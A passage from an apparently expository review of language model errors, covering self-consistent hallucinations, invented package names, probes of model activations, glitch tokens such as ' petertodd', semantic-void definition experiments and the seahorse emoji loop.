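That failure follows almost by definition, because identical answers have zero entropy. As the models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, varying errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Larger models of this kind therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are self-consistent. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. These proportions may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

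### Package names that do not exist

Programmers build software partly from *packages*, ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. This is dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it. The errors are also convenient for research because anyone can check whether a name is in the registry.

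Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the invented name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never appeared again.

No single probability can explain this split. For 43% of the names to reappear ten times in a row, each would need about a 92% chance of reappearing each time, but then practically none would disappear completely. So some of the inventions must have been accidents of sampling, while others have a stable cause.

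Other measurements also suggest that sampling has a limited effect. The rate of invented names in OpenAI's models rose only slightly between temperatures 0 and 1, though it rose sharply above that. Excluding improbable tokens did not lower the rate. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), greedy decoding, which removes chance from the choice of tokens, reduced the share of Python packages that did not exist by only about a fifth, from 24.7% under ordinary sampling to 19.3%.

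Spracklen and colleagues checked some obvious sources for the invented Python names. Misspellings can't explain most of them, since only 13% were within two characters of a real name and almost half were at least six characters away. Packages that had since been deleted from PyPI accounted for only 0.17%. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the models presented as Python packages.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the survey on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names. More than half of these were one character away from a real name, a much larger share than among all the invented names in the older survey. Each prompt ran only once per model, so the results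 show how far models agree but not how often one model repeats an invented name.

### Questions about made-up concepts

Several models might have picked up the same wrong package name from a tutorial on the web. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used questions that no tutorial could answer. They asked one model to make up a concept, for example in physics, write a multiple-choice question about it and mark one of four options as correct. Another model then answered the question in a fresh session, with the options shuffled.

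None of the options is factually correct, so one would expect the second model to pick the marked option 25% of the time. The average for 13 models from four families was 54%, excluding questions a model refused to answer. When the first model wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept before writing the question, the average rose to 86%, although the second model never saw the paragraph.

Zhou and colleagues call this a "shared imagination space". A more ordinary explanation is that the questions contain cues to their answers. For most models, the option marked correct was the longest of the four in over half of the questions that followed a paragraph. The option to which a model assigned the highest probability as free text was also correct more often than chance. Neither cue alone explained the results, and three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models.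 But like the models, the researchers did better on questions that followed a paragraph, and a model could combine many weak cues that people overlook.

Questions about invented short stories support the same conclusion. One asked what message was hidden in an antique locket that Sarah discovered in the basement, and the answer marked correct was "A secret code". Models again agreed more often than chance, but writing a story first raised the average only from 54% to 58%. If models shared a stock of fantasies, writing first should have produced a large increase here too. The large increase for technical concepts more likely comes from the wording of the questions, which can hint at how the concept works.

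### Does shared training data explain the agreement?

The obvious explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same public text. Zhou and colleagues reached it by elimination. BERT, GPT-2 and other models from before ChatGPT scored at or just above chance on the made-up questions, even one with 20 billion adjustable numbers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well, even in versions without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That seems to leave the pretraining text as the explanation. However, the older models were poor at multiple-choice questions of any kind, so they might have failed even if they had the same associations.

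Package names are a better test, because a model has to produce the whole name instead of choosing from four options. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. These included three GPT models, four CodeLlama models and three DeepSeek models, and models in the same family presumably had much of their training data in common. If shared text were enough, they should have invented the same names. Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of names that both invented by the number that either did. The overlap was 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, but only 18% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

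Shared text may still explain the most frequent inventions. The 104 names that all five models invented are less than 5% of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, but they account for 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. Each model also invented many rare names, most of which no other model produced.

Churilov suggests two ways a name could become popular. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which every company's model then learns. Or the models may extend a naming convention too far. For example, programmers who use the Ember framework write "@ember/service" in their code, and models generate instructions to install a package of that name, but that module exists only as part of Ember's main package. In the second case, the models have learned the same real pattern and applied it where it fails, rather than copying the false instruction. Searching the training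 data would be the direct way to tell copying from overextension, but neither Churilov nor Zhou and colleagues did this.

On ordinary questions of fact, Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two models' consistent errors. Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer in every sample for some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of these. Llama is five times larger and presumably could answer some of them correctly, so two equally capable models might share more errors. Still, some stable errors are evidently specific to one model. Tan and colleagues suspect that stable errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not test either explanation.

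### When the activations favour the right answer

A wrong answer is weaker evidence of what a model represents if the model's activations favour a different answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of small Mistral and Llama models to predict whether an answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions with one of the Mistral models, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.85, while the best method that used only the output probabilities reached 0.75.

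The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped little when the model usually answered correctly. But when the model mostly gave a wrong answer, or gave many different answers, accuracy sometimes rose by 30 to 40 percentage points over its normal output. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the activations can be used to identify the right answer even when the model usually outputs a wrong one.

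For this to work, the right answer had to be among the 30 samples, and the probe judged each answer only after the model had written it. So the experiment shows something like recognition, which is easier than recall. A student who can't recall a name may still be able to pick it from a list.

A model's activations also seem to reveal uncertain guesses more readily than consistent mistakes. Orgad and colleagues sorted the trivia questions by how the 30 answers varied and trained probes to tell the categories apart. The probes detected questions with more than ten different answers well (0.84 to 0.90), but did much worse when one wrong answer made up at least half of the samples (0.59 to 0.67). Tan and colleagues likewise found that probes are less accurate on self-consistent errors. Such errors don't always come from missing knowledge, since *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models giving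 wrong answers with high certainty and low semantic entropy despite having the correct knowledge.

Some researchers had compared the mismatch between activations and output to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues responded to this comparison in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a year before Orgad and colleagues published their results. They tested probes against the direct answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were always more accurate on average, but their lead ranged from less than one percentage point to about 20.

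In two of the three sets, the probe rarely gave high confidence to the right answer when the output gave high confidence to a wrong one. The third set had many such cases, but also many in which the probe was wrong. More often the output was confidently wrong while the probe was uncertain, so the probe's advantage came from better calibration. In other cases the probe and the output did well on different questions. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which would be impossible if the output were a corrupted version of what the probe reads. The model apparently computes answers along several partly separate pathways, and a probe can draw on one that has little influence on the output.

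The probes also had an unfair advantage, because they learned from labeled examples of right and wrong answers and the models did not. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its output beat the probe on two of the three sets. This criticism may not apply to the newer models that Orgad and colleagues studied, though their probes also learned from labeled answers. When a probe trained on one type of task was tested on another, it rarely did better than the output probabilities alone, which is evidence against a single internal record of what is true.

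### Hallucination as an error about a world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that a hallucination is inaccurate world modelling that shows in the output. If this were right, every invented fact would by definition be evidence of a faulty world model.

Their formal version needs a *reference world*, which fixes what is true, a specification of how much of that world the model has access to, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if any of its claims is false in the reference world. Suppose a text says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer contradicts the text, so it is a hallucination if the text is the reference world, but not if the real world is.

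The definition is useful because researchers can easily choose the wrong reference. An earlier version of Churilov's list included 26 names that the models had not invented. The models had correctly written the name a program uses to load a package, which can differ from the package's name in the registry. The date matters too, because within about six months somebody had registered 25 of the names that did not exist when the models produced them.

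But this test compares only the output with the reference world and doesn't examine the inside of the model. If a model gives the right answer in 28 of 30 samples, the other two are hallucinations, even though its representation of the fact may be good. The three birthdays contradict each other, so they can't all come from one false picture of Adam Kalai.

An invented package name that appears in ten out of ten runs is more likely to reflect a false picture of the world than one that changes. If the model represented the package as existing, it should also classify the name as valid when asked. Spracklen and colleagues tested four models on whether names were valid Python packages, and three classified their own inventions as invalid more than 75% of the time. The test did not separate recurring names from one-off inventions, so the models may still classify some recurring names as valid.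 For the names they reject, a tendency to combine words into plausible names is a better explanation than a false representation of what PyPI contains.

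## Glitch tokens, and the meanings models give to strings they never learned

When a model invents a package name, it combines words it has learned. It has learned much less about a *glitch token*, a string that has its own entry in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in the training text. Prompts that contain one can produce very strange answers. Some are gibberish, but others, surprisingly, return repeatedly to the same elaborate themes.

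### How the tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they found these tokens by accident. They had clustered the embeddings of the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre to see whether the clusters had themes. The same few tokens kept turning up, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". The space before a word is often part of its token. These tokens lay close to the *centroid*, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from the centroid, while most tokens are about 1 away.

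The researchers found nothing useful in a web search for the strings, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute" and repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat the strings, using twelve wordings of the request at temperature zero. Some completions were evasions, such as "I can't hear you", or insults, such as "You're a jerk". Others substituted an unrelated word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline".

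To find more cases, Rumbelow and Watkins asked the same model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, then tested the few thousand suspect tokens on ChatGPT. This left 374 problematic tokens. About 241 of these were ordinary fragments that rarely stand alone, like "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". That mistake shows only that the model has learned which word the fragment belongs to. The other 133 or so were truly strange.

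Many of the strange tokens produced different completions from run to run, even at temperature zero. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", the model wrote "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that rounding errors determine which of the nearly tied continuations the model produces, and that glitch tokens make such ties common because the model has no good basis for ranking one continuation above another. If so, the near-tie is a property of the model, but which sentence it writes is chance.

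Watkins noticed that the completions could also change entirely when "Please can you" became "Can you please", or when single quotation marks became double ones. Even a stable substitution didn't necessarily mean anything. For a while ChatGPT reliably repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", but a couple of weeks later it wrote "406", and after that it stopped in the middle of its answer.

### A vocabulary built on different text

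Engineers usually build a tokenizer before they train the model. The program starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pieces that often appear next to each other in a sample of text. A string that is common enough in that sample gets its own token. The model then trains on other text, which may be more carefully filtered.

Several glitch tokens seem to come from pages that a filter would remove from the training data. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" probably comes from the software of an online shop, and "ForgeModLoader" from a log file of the game Minecraft. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that " davidjl" refers to a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. If the training data omit that forum, the token stays in the vocabulary, but the model has almost no text from which to learn it.

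Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text, apart from a routine shrinkage that some models apply to all their weights. A token that never occurs therefore keeps roughly the random numbers it started with, or drifts towards zero. The model's layers have learned to process trained embeddings, so such a token is a distribution gap inside the vocabulary itself. (The opposite gap, a thing for which there is no output token, matters for the missing seahorse emoji.)

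Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this explanation to find under-trained tokens automatically. Their method also exploits the output side of the model. At every training step, the scores of tokens that were not the correct next token go down. A token that is never correct receives much the same push every time, so the output embeddings of untrained tokens end up pointing in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens that are known to be unused, call the average $u$, and compute a distance for every other token $i$:

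$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

Here $E_i$ is the token's output embedding. The distance is 0 if the embedding points in the same direction as $u$ and 1 if the two are perpendicular, so a small distance suggests that the token is under-trained. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they used the length of the input embedding instead. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very probable. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

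The researchers could check the method on OLMo because its training data are public. Both indicators closely followed how often each token occurred in training. When the researchers tested 49,575 tokens instead of only the top 2%, they confirmed 191, and 175 of them were in that top 2%. Across the models they studied, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained.

Comparing models gives the best evidence that glitch tokens arise when a tokenizer and a model are trained on different data. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, had only ten confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo, which uses nearly the same tokenizer but different training data, had almost 180. GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200, while the two GPT-2 models had 49 and 67. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so the string alone doesn't make it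 one.

Other detectors also rely on the position of the embeddings. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Yuxi Li and colleagues analysed 7,895 glitch tokens and built a tool that looks for clusters of them in the embedding space.

### The same letters as different tokens

If the token causes the anomaly, the anomaly should disappear when the model receives the same letters as different tokens. In February 2023, OpenAI changed ChatGPT, apparently so that the model received " petertodd" as "pet", "erto" and "dd". ChatGPT wrote eerie poems about " petertodd" before the change, but afterwards it wrote bad poems about a Bitcoin developer.

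Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested this idea systematically in ten open models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. They replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model's weights. For example, when a model received "fortawesome", which belongs to an icon library, as one token, it described a game about building forts. After the replacement, it described the icons. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens passed the tests after being replaced.

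The repair depended heavily on the choice of pieces. Undoing the last merge repaired only about 40% of the tokens in three models, and splitting them into single characters or bytes repaired about half at best. The program had to search for a good split of each token, and tests with separate prompts confirmed the result.

These figures use a much broader definition of a glitch token than Land and Bartolo's. A token counted as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed at least one test. In Llama-3.1-8B that was 22,026 tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The model has presumably seen most of the 22,026 often enough to use them, but can't spell them or count their characters. Five of the models still failed at least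 one practical task, such as copying text exactly, on 71% of a sample of these faulty tokens.

### " petertodd" and " Leilan"

Under-training explains why a token causes erratic output, but Watkins (2023) argued in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* that it doesn't explain the content of that output. He thought that in GPT-3, " petertodd" stood for a kind of universal antagonist and " Leilan" for a great mother goddess, and that these characters persisted across very different prompts.

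The first token comes from the username of the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd. The outputs are not evidence about him, and Watkins says at the start of his post that he is writing about the token, not the man.

His interest began when he added "immediately" to a request to repeat the string, and the model wrote, letter by letter, "nothing is fair in this world of madness". He then asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from various stories was most closely related to " petertodd", 250 times for each story at temperature 0.7. The most common answer was Satan for the Bible (75 times), Sauron for *The Lord of the Rings* (78), Voldemort for *Harry Potter* (89) and the Master, the main villain, for *Doctor Who* (151). The answers for Hindu deities were more evenly spread, with Shiva named 58 times, Vishnu 48 and Brahma 41.

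The models responded to " Leilan" just as consistently. Watkins gave three versions of GPT-3 the opening "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times each. A goddess was mentioned in 93% of completions from text-davinci-003, 67% from davinci-instruct-beta and 43% from the base model, davinci. Stories about both tokens often described twin deities of light and darkness.

Sampling noise can't produce the same villain 151 times in 250 attempts. But the prompts were often leading. A request for a Bible character has few famous answers, and the post doesn't report how often another meaningless name would be matched with Satan. In one mock interview, Watkins's question described " petertodd" as part dark wizard and part terrifying monster, and he admits that the reply was not very surprising.

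He also selected and reused striking samples. In one case he asked what kind of astronomical object " petertodd" would be, put the most intriguing lines of the answer into the next prompt, and got a stream of malevolent statements. This procedure could probably make many tokens sound sinister, because the model continues the tone of the existing text.

However, leading prompts can't explain the results that Watkins checked against controls. He asked text-davinci-003 the same questions about "petertogg", a made-up name, and " gmaxwell", a glitch token from the username of another Bitcoin developer. The table shows the approximate share of completions that mentioned artificial intelligence.

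| Question | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get if you cross it with language? | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| What if it steered human civilisation? | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Tell me something reassuring about it | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The wording was identical apart from the name, so something about this token, in this model, favoured the theme of AI. Its fixed position in embedding space would be enough to explain this. Even a barely trained embedding is a fixed list of numbers, and if it happens to resemble the embeddings of words like "tyrant", it will do so in every prompt. An accident of position would therefore produce consistency across prompts, so this consistency doesn't show that the model learned a character from the text.

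If a token's position in embedding space is an accident, its character should change in a model with a different embedding. Watkins's results fit this prediction only loosely. The base model and davinci-instruct-beta associated " petertodd" with an anti-hero, but text-davinci-003 made it a hero and named the priest Melchizedek as its biblical counterpart. The reversal could also come from training that made the model more agreeable, which is Watkins's explanation. In text-davinci-003, " petertodd" and " Leilan" were often allies. When Watkins asked it for 2,000 poems about " petertodd", 1,042 mentioned " Leilan" and only 12 mentioned " petertodd".

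The " Leilan" outputs have a more specific explanation in the training text. Leilan is a winged warrior associated with fire in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game, and files related to the game turned up in the public part of the data used to build the vocabulary. Tell Leilan is also an archaeological site in Syria, in a region where people worshipped the goddesses Inanna and Ishtar. Watkins found two pieces of fan fiction in which Leilan fights Satan. No traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan, but a model that saw the token a few times in these contexts could easily produce a Mesopotamian warrior goddess. Cryptocurrency, another frequent theme of the " petertodd" completions, has an equally obvious source. An accident of position seems the better guess for the villains, which have no such source.

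### Word salad and thin meanings

The distances in GPT-J suggest a difference between the two kinds of glitch token. Rumbelow and Watkins list the 50 tokens closest to the centroid of its token embeddings, which include " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " attRot" but neither " petertodd" nor " Leilan". When asked to repeat " attRot", GPT-3 spelled out something like "hollow bye yellow bye yellow". A token that never occurred in training should produce this sort of word salad or a generic evasion, while one that occurred a few times may have acquired a slight but stable meaning. GPT-J's distances are imperfect evidence about GPT-3, which was trained on different data and whose embeddings OpenAI has not released.

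The same token can produce stable associations or nonsense, depending on the question. " petertodd" had stable associations when Watkins asked for stories, but when asked to spell it, the model produced nonsense such as "dinaminological". The model had apparently learned something about the words that appear near the token without learning its letters. According to Willison, GPT-4 had partial information about the letters of " davidjl", which it treated as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

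The evidence for thin meanings is better in newer models. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The language and script were wrong, but the meaning was nearly right, which would be very unlikely if the embedding were random.

Finke found such tokens through gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI whose vocabulary covers the one GPT-5 uses. He selected Chinese tokens with unusually long embeddings, many of them phrases from gambling and adult websites, and asked GPT-5 four times to translate each one. Of the 49 tokens he lists, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and got 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, was always right, so the phrases themselves were not too hard to translate.

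This split suggests that GPT-5's training data included some of the phrases but few or no instances of others. OpenAI's models also tended to give more correct answers for tokens with more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (the rank correlation was about 0.45). Finke points out that GitHub need not be the source, since a phrase that is common there may be common everywhere. His selection rule is puzzling, because untrained tokens ought to have short embeddings, not long ones. A reader of the article warned that many factors affect an embedding's length. The translations are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on why the embeddings are long.

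### Defining points that match no word

Watkins then asked what a model does with an embedding that belongs to no token. The idea came from experiments in which he changed the first letter GPT-J gave for a word by shifting the word's embedding. Small shifts left the word's meaning intact. With larger ones, GPT-J's definition of "hatred" changed from "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" to a person outside a particular group, and later to a period of time. Shifts in random directions had the same effect.

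In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Watkins inserted random points into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", in place of the dots. He sampled 100 points at each of 112 distances from the centroid. *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024) reports that 95% of real tokens lie in a narrow band, between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. The definitions changed with distance in a fairly regular way.

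| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | A person who is a member of a group |
| About 1 | Group members, people with power, states of being |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | Also religious orders, royalty, holes, animals and plants |
| 5 to 10 | The greatest variety, including many small, round or flat objects |
| Over 500 | Mostly a member of a group with something in common |

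Watkins described this as a primitive and "rather bizarre" ontology, with basic concepts arranged in layers around the centre. He said the concepts seemed to belong to a premodern world or a child's picture book, but that he had "no idea what this means", and he asked readers for explanations.

Some of them replied that the narrow band was a consequence of geometry. The squared distance between a random point and the centre of its cloud is a sum of thousands of small squares, so the chance variations largely cancel and nearly all points end up at a similar distance. This would happen even if the tokens had no meaning, so the band is not evidence of an arrangement of concepts. However, the geometry doesn't explain the definitions.

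A second objection concerned *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the numbers before a layer uses them. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, the point where all the numbers are zero. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so a point at distance $r$ from the centroid is about

$$\sqrt{1.718^2 + r^2}$$

from the origin. For ordinary tokens, with $r = 1$, this gives 1.99, which matches the measured average of about 2. After the vector is rescaled to a standard length, the part that lies along the direction of the centroid is 1.718 divided by this expression. That is 0.86 at a distance of 1, 0.32 at 5 and 0.02 at 100.

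At distances of 100 and 10,000, then, the first layer receives almost the same kind of input, a random direction with hardly any trace of the centroid, so the outermost strata can't be separate regions of meaning for that layer. Distance still matters in the residual stream, because later layers add their results to a vector so large that they barely change it. This may be why the definitions become generic again far from the centre.

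The path of "hatred" also fits the ontology poorly. If the space were organised from general concepts to specific ones, a word losing its detail should pass through something like "an emotion" or "a feeling". "Hatred" did become a vague feeling of hatred, but then it jumped to group membership.

### The same definitions with nothing to define

The most informative control, in *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* (Watkins, 2024), removes the point altogether and prompts models for a typical definition of an empty pair of quotation marks. With greedy decoding, GPT-J's definition was a person who belongs to a group with a common characteristic. The base version of GPT-4 gave "a person who is not a member of the clergy" for eleven different wordings of the prompt.

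Watkins took this as evidence against the objection about layer normalisation, since the prompt contained only ordinary tokens. He is right that the themes can appear without an unusual embedding, but this counts at least as strongly against his own reading. If the same definitions appear when there is no point in embedding space to define, they can't be descriptions of places in that space. Layer normalisation may still help determine which points the model treats as blank.

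The wording of the prompt also affects the answer near the centroid. When Watkins changed it to "According to the dictionary, '…' means", GPT-J no longer described a person at a distance of 0.1, and about 90% of the definitions were "to be" or "to become". With nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-4's base model gave the definition about the clergy after "According to the dictionary", but "to make a hole in something" after "According to my dictionary". If there were a stable concept at the centre, these changes in wording should not change its definition from a person to a verb.

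A commenter on the post proposed that when the word is missing, attention has no information to carry to the place where the model writes its definition, so more general tendencies determine the output. One of these is repetition, which would explain definitions such as "a thing that is not a thing". To test this, the commenter suggested blocking attention to the first "thing" when the model is about to repeat it. If the explanation is right, the model should then write a sensible condition instead.

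This would also explain the glitch tokens. When Watkins asked GPT-3 to define " guiActiveUn", it described a person who is not a member of a particular group, as GPT-J did for random points. The model seems to treat the token much like a blank.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, can make a model's definition look more specific than it is. Suppose that 5% of the definitions a model might write begin with "a person" and no other opening exceeds 4%. Greedy decoding will then begin with "a person" every time, although 95% of the possible definitions begin differently. It makes the same kind of choice at each later step, so the complete definition may be very improbable and still appear in every run.

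Another commenter used this argument to explain why several models defined random points as a person outside the Mormon church, giving the church's full official name. The definition started with the bland phrase "a person who is not a member of the". "Church" is a natural next word, and only a few names commonly follow it. Watkins had given GPT-4's base model the definition up to "Church" at temperature 0.5, and over 30% of the completions named the Mormon church, while nearly all the others named the Church of England. The commenter predicted that sampling at temperature 1 would produce a much more representative set of definitions.

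Watkins repeated the experiment with random points in 16 base models, including GPT-J. Group membership was the most common theme, and eight models produced the sentence about the Mormon church word for word. He called this an unexpected kind of universality. But models that learn from similar English text will learn similar ways of wording definitions, so they can produce similar outputs without sharing a world model.

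He reasonably replied that the themes don't match how often a subject comes up. The Catholic Church is far larger than the Church of England but rarely appeared, and communist parties appeared often while the Democrats and Republicans never did. But the prediction of the next word depends on how often that word follows the particular phrase. "Member of the Communist Party" is a stock expression from the McCarthy era, while people usually say "a Catholic" or "a Republican" rather than "a member of" the church or party. The small round objects and the holes are harder to explain this way, and nobody in the discussion had a convincing account of them.

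A similar effect appeared in Claude Opus 5 in 2026, this time with a whole passage missing from the prompt. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) sent the model the words "see the below" followed only by a dash. Claude responded as if it had received some other text, and when questioned, it still answered that this text had been in the prompt. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes 649 trials with similar punctuation, one of which produced a long text about a cartographer.

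The prompt in Hruss's post uses ordinary words and punctuation, and nobody has shown that any of its tokens is under-trained. Tang and colleagues nevertheless cite the post as a case of glitch tokens in a current model. Hruss thinks Claude treats the message as unfinished and continues it, as a model does before it has learned to act as an assistant. The content it adds depends on the prompt. When Hruss changed the words to "see the math proof below", Claude supplied a proof that was not very good.

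## Loops over a seahorse emoji that Unicode does not contain

Unlike glitch tokens, which are a gap on a model's input side, the seahorse emoji is a gap on the output side. A model can apparently represent the idea of a seahorse emoji, but there is no such character for it to print. *Unicode*, the standard that gives every character a number so that different devices can display the same text, contains nearly 4,000 emoji, including a dolphin, a squid, a lobster and a jellyfish, but no seahorse.

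### What the models did

On 6 September 2025, a user posted on X that ChatGPT couldn't answer correctly when asked about a seahorse emoji. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a test released within days, credits that post, and Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* also mentions Claude and Gemini. A model would typically answer that the emoji exists, print a fish or a horse, say it was the wrong animal, and try again.

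The loops ended in different ways. In one of SeahorseBench's transcripts, the Chinese model Kimi K2 printed a unicorn and then a horse three times, rejected each one, and concluded that there is no official seahorse emoji. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b proposed the dolphin more than 20 times in its reasoning, interspersed with remarks such as "I'm stuck", and never reached an answer. Qwen2.5 7B printed a dinosaur, described it as part of the fish family, and stopped.

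heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* took the behaviour as a sign that ChatGPT is keen to give a definite answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Training that rewards guessing may well contribute to the initial "yes". But it doesn't explain why a fish comes next, or why the model immediately calls the fish wrong.

By late November 2025, some models were answering correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* shows eight answers to the request "Show me a seahorse emoji". Three said there isn't one, and the other five treated the emoji as real. One of those five went through dozens of animals, said that the real seahorse emoji doesn't exist, offered a crab instead, and then kept searching.

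### From "seahorse" and "emoji" to a fish

The best-known explanation comes from Theia Vogel, an independent researcher who writes the blog VGEL.ME. She used the *logit lens*, a method that the blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced for looking at a model's intermediate layers. A model normally computes logits only from its last layer. The lens does the same calculation on the residual stream at an earlier layer $\ell$:

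$$\text{logits}_\ell = U \cdot \text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $U$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped at that layer.

*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) retells Vogel's finding that, before the last step, the model builds something that works like "seahorse" plus "emoji". It prepares emoji that exist in the same way, so "horse" plus "emoji" leads to the horse emoji. The lens requires access to a model's weights, and Llama 3 is the only open model that Spicker lists. One can only infer from their similar behaviour that GPT-5 and Claude do the same.

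The final step can print only a token, not a combination of ideas. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang, in which the model compares its residual stream with the vector of every token and outputs the closest one. The comparison is a *dot product*, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose each list has only three numbers, which stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the model has built (2, 1, 3). The vectors in this table are invented.

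| Possible output | Its vector | Dot product with (2, 1, 3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (2, 0, 2) | 10 | 86% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 2, 2) | 8 | 12% |
| Smiley | (0, 0, 2) | 6 | 2% |
| The word "seahorse" | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.6% |

The fish scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 10 and wins. If the vocabulary had a seahorse emoji with the vector (2, 1, 2), it would score 11 and get 70% of the probability, and the fish would drop to 26%. So the wrong answer in the table is more probable than the right answer would be if it existed. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they don't show that the best match is missing.

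The model then reads the fish as part of its own text. Naming an emoji already in the text is easy, so the model correctly writes that this one is a fish. But the text still contains the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, which makes another attempt a natural continuation. Suppose rejecting the fish lowers the first number from 2 to 0.5. The fish now scores 7 and the horse 8, so the model prints a horse. The repeated dolphins from gpt-oss-20b suggest that a rejection doesn't always shift the scores enough to change which emoji scores highest.

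Tokenizers often split a real emoji into *bytes*, the small units in which computers store text, instead of representing it as a single token. The usual encoding uses four bytes for a typical emoji. The tropical fish, horse and dolphin emoji share their first three bytes and differ only in the last, so a model can output three of the four bytes before it has to select one of these animals.

Spicker describes the problem as a closed vocabulary without a seahorse token, and says that a model also can't produce emoji newer than its vocabulary. But many tokenizers have a token for every possible byte, so a model using one can in principle write any character if it learns the right sequence of bytes. That includes the lighthouse from the new list described by Broni (2026) in *What's New In Unicode 18.0*. The seahorse has no such sequence because it is still not in Unicode.

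Spicker also compares the case to Reddit reports, not all of which he could verify, that models deny that "ununderstandable" is a word or define it wrongly. That seems to be a different problem, because a model can spell the word from common pieces but has no seahorse emoji to output. The word's rarity in the training text is a simpler explanation for these errors.

### What the logit lens can't settle

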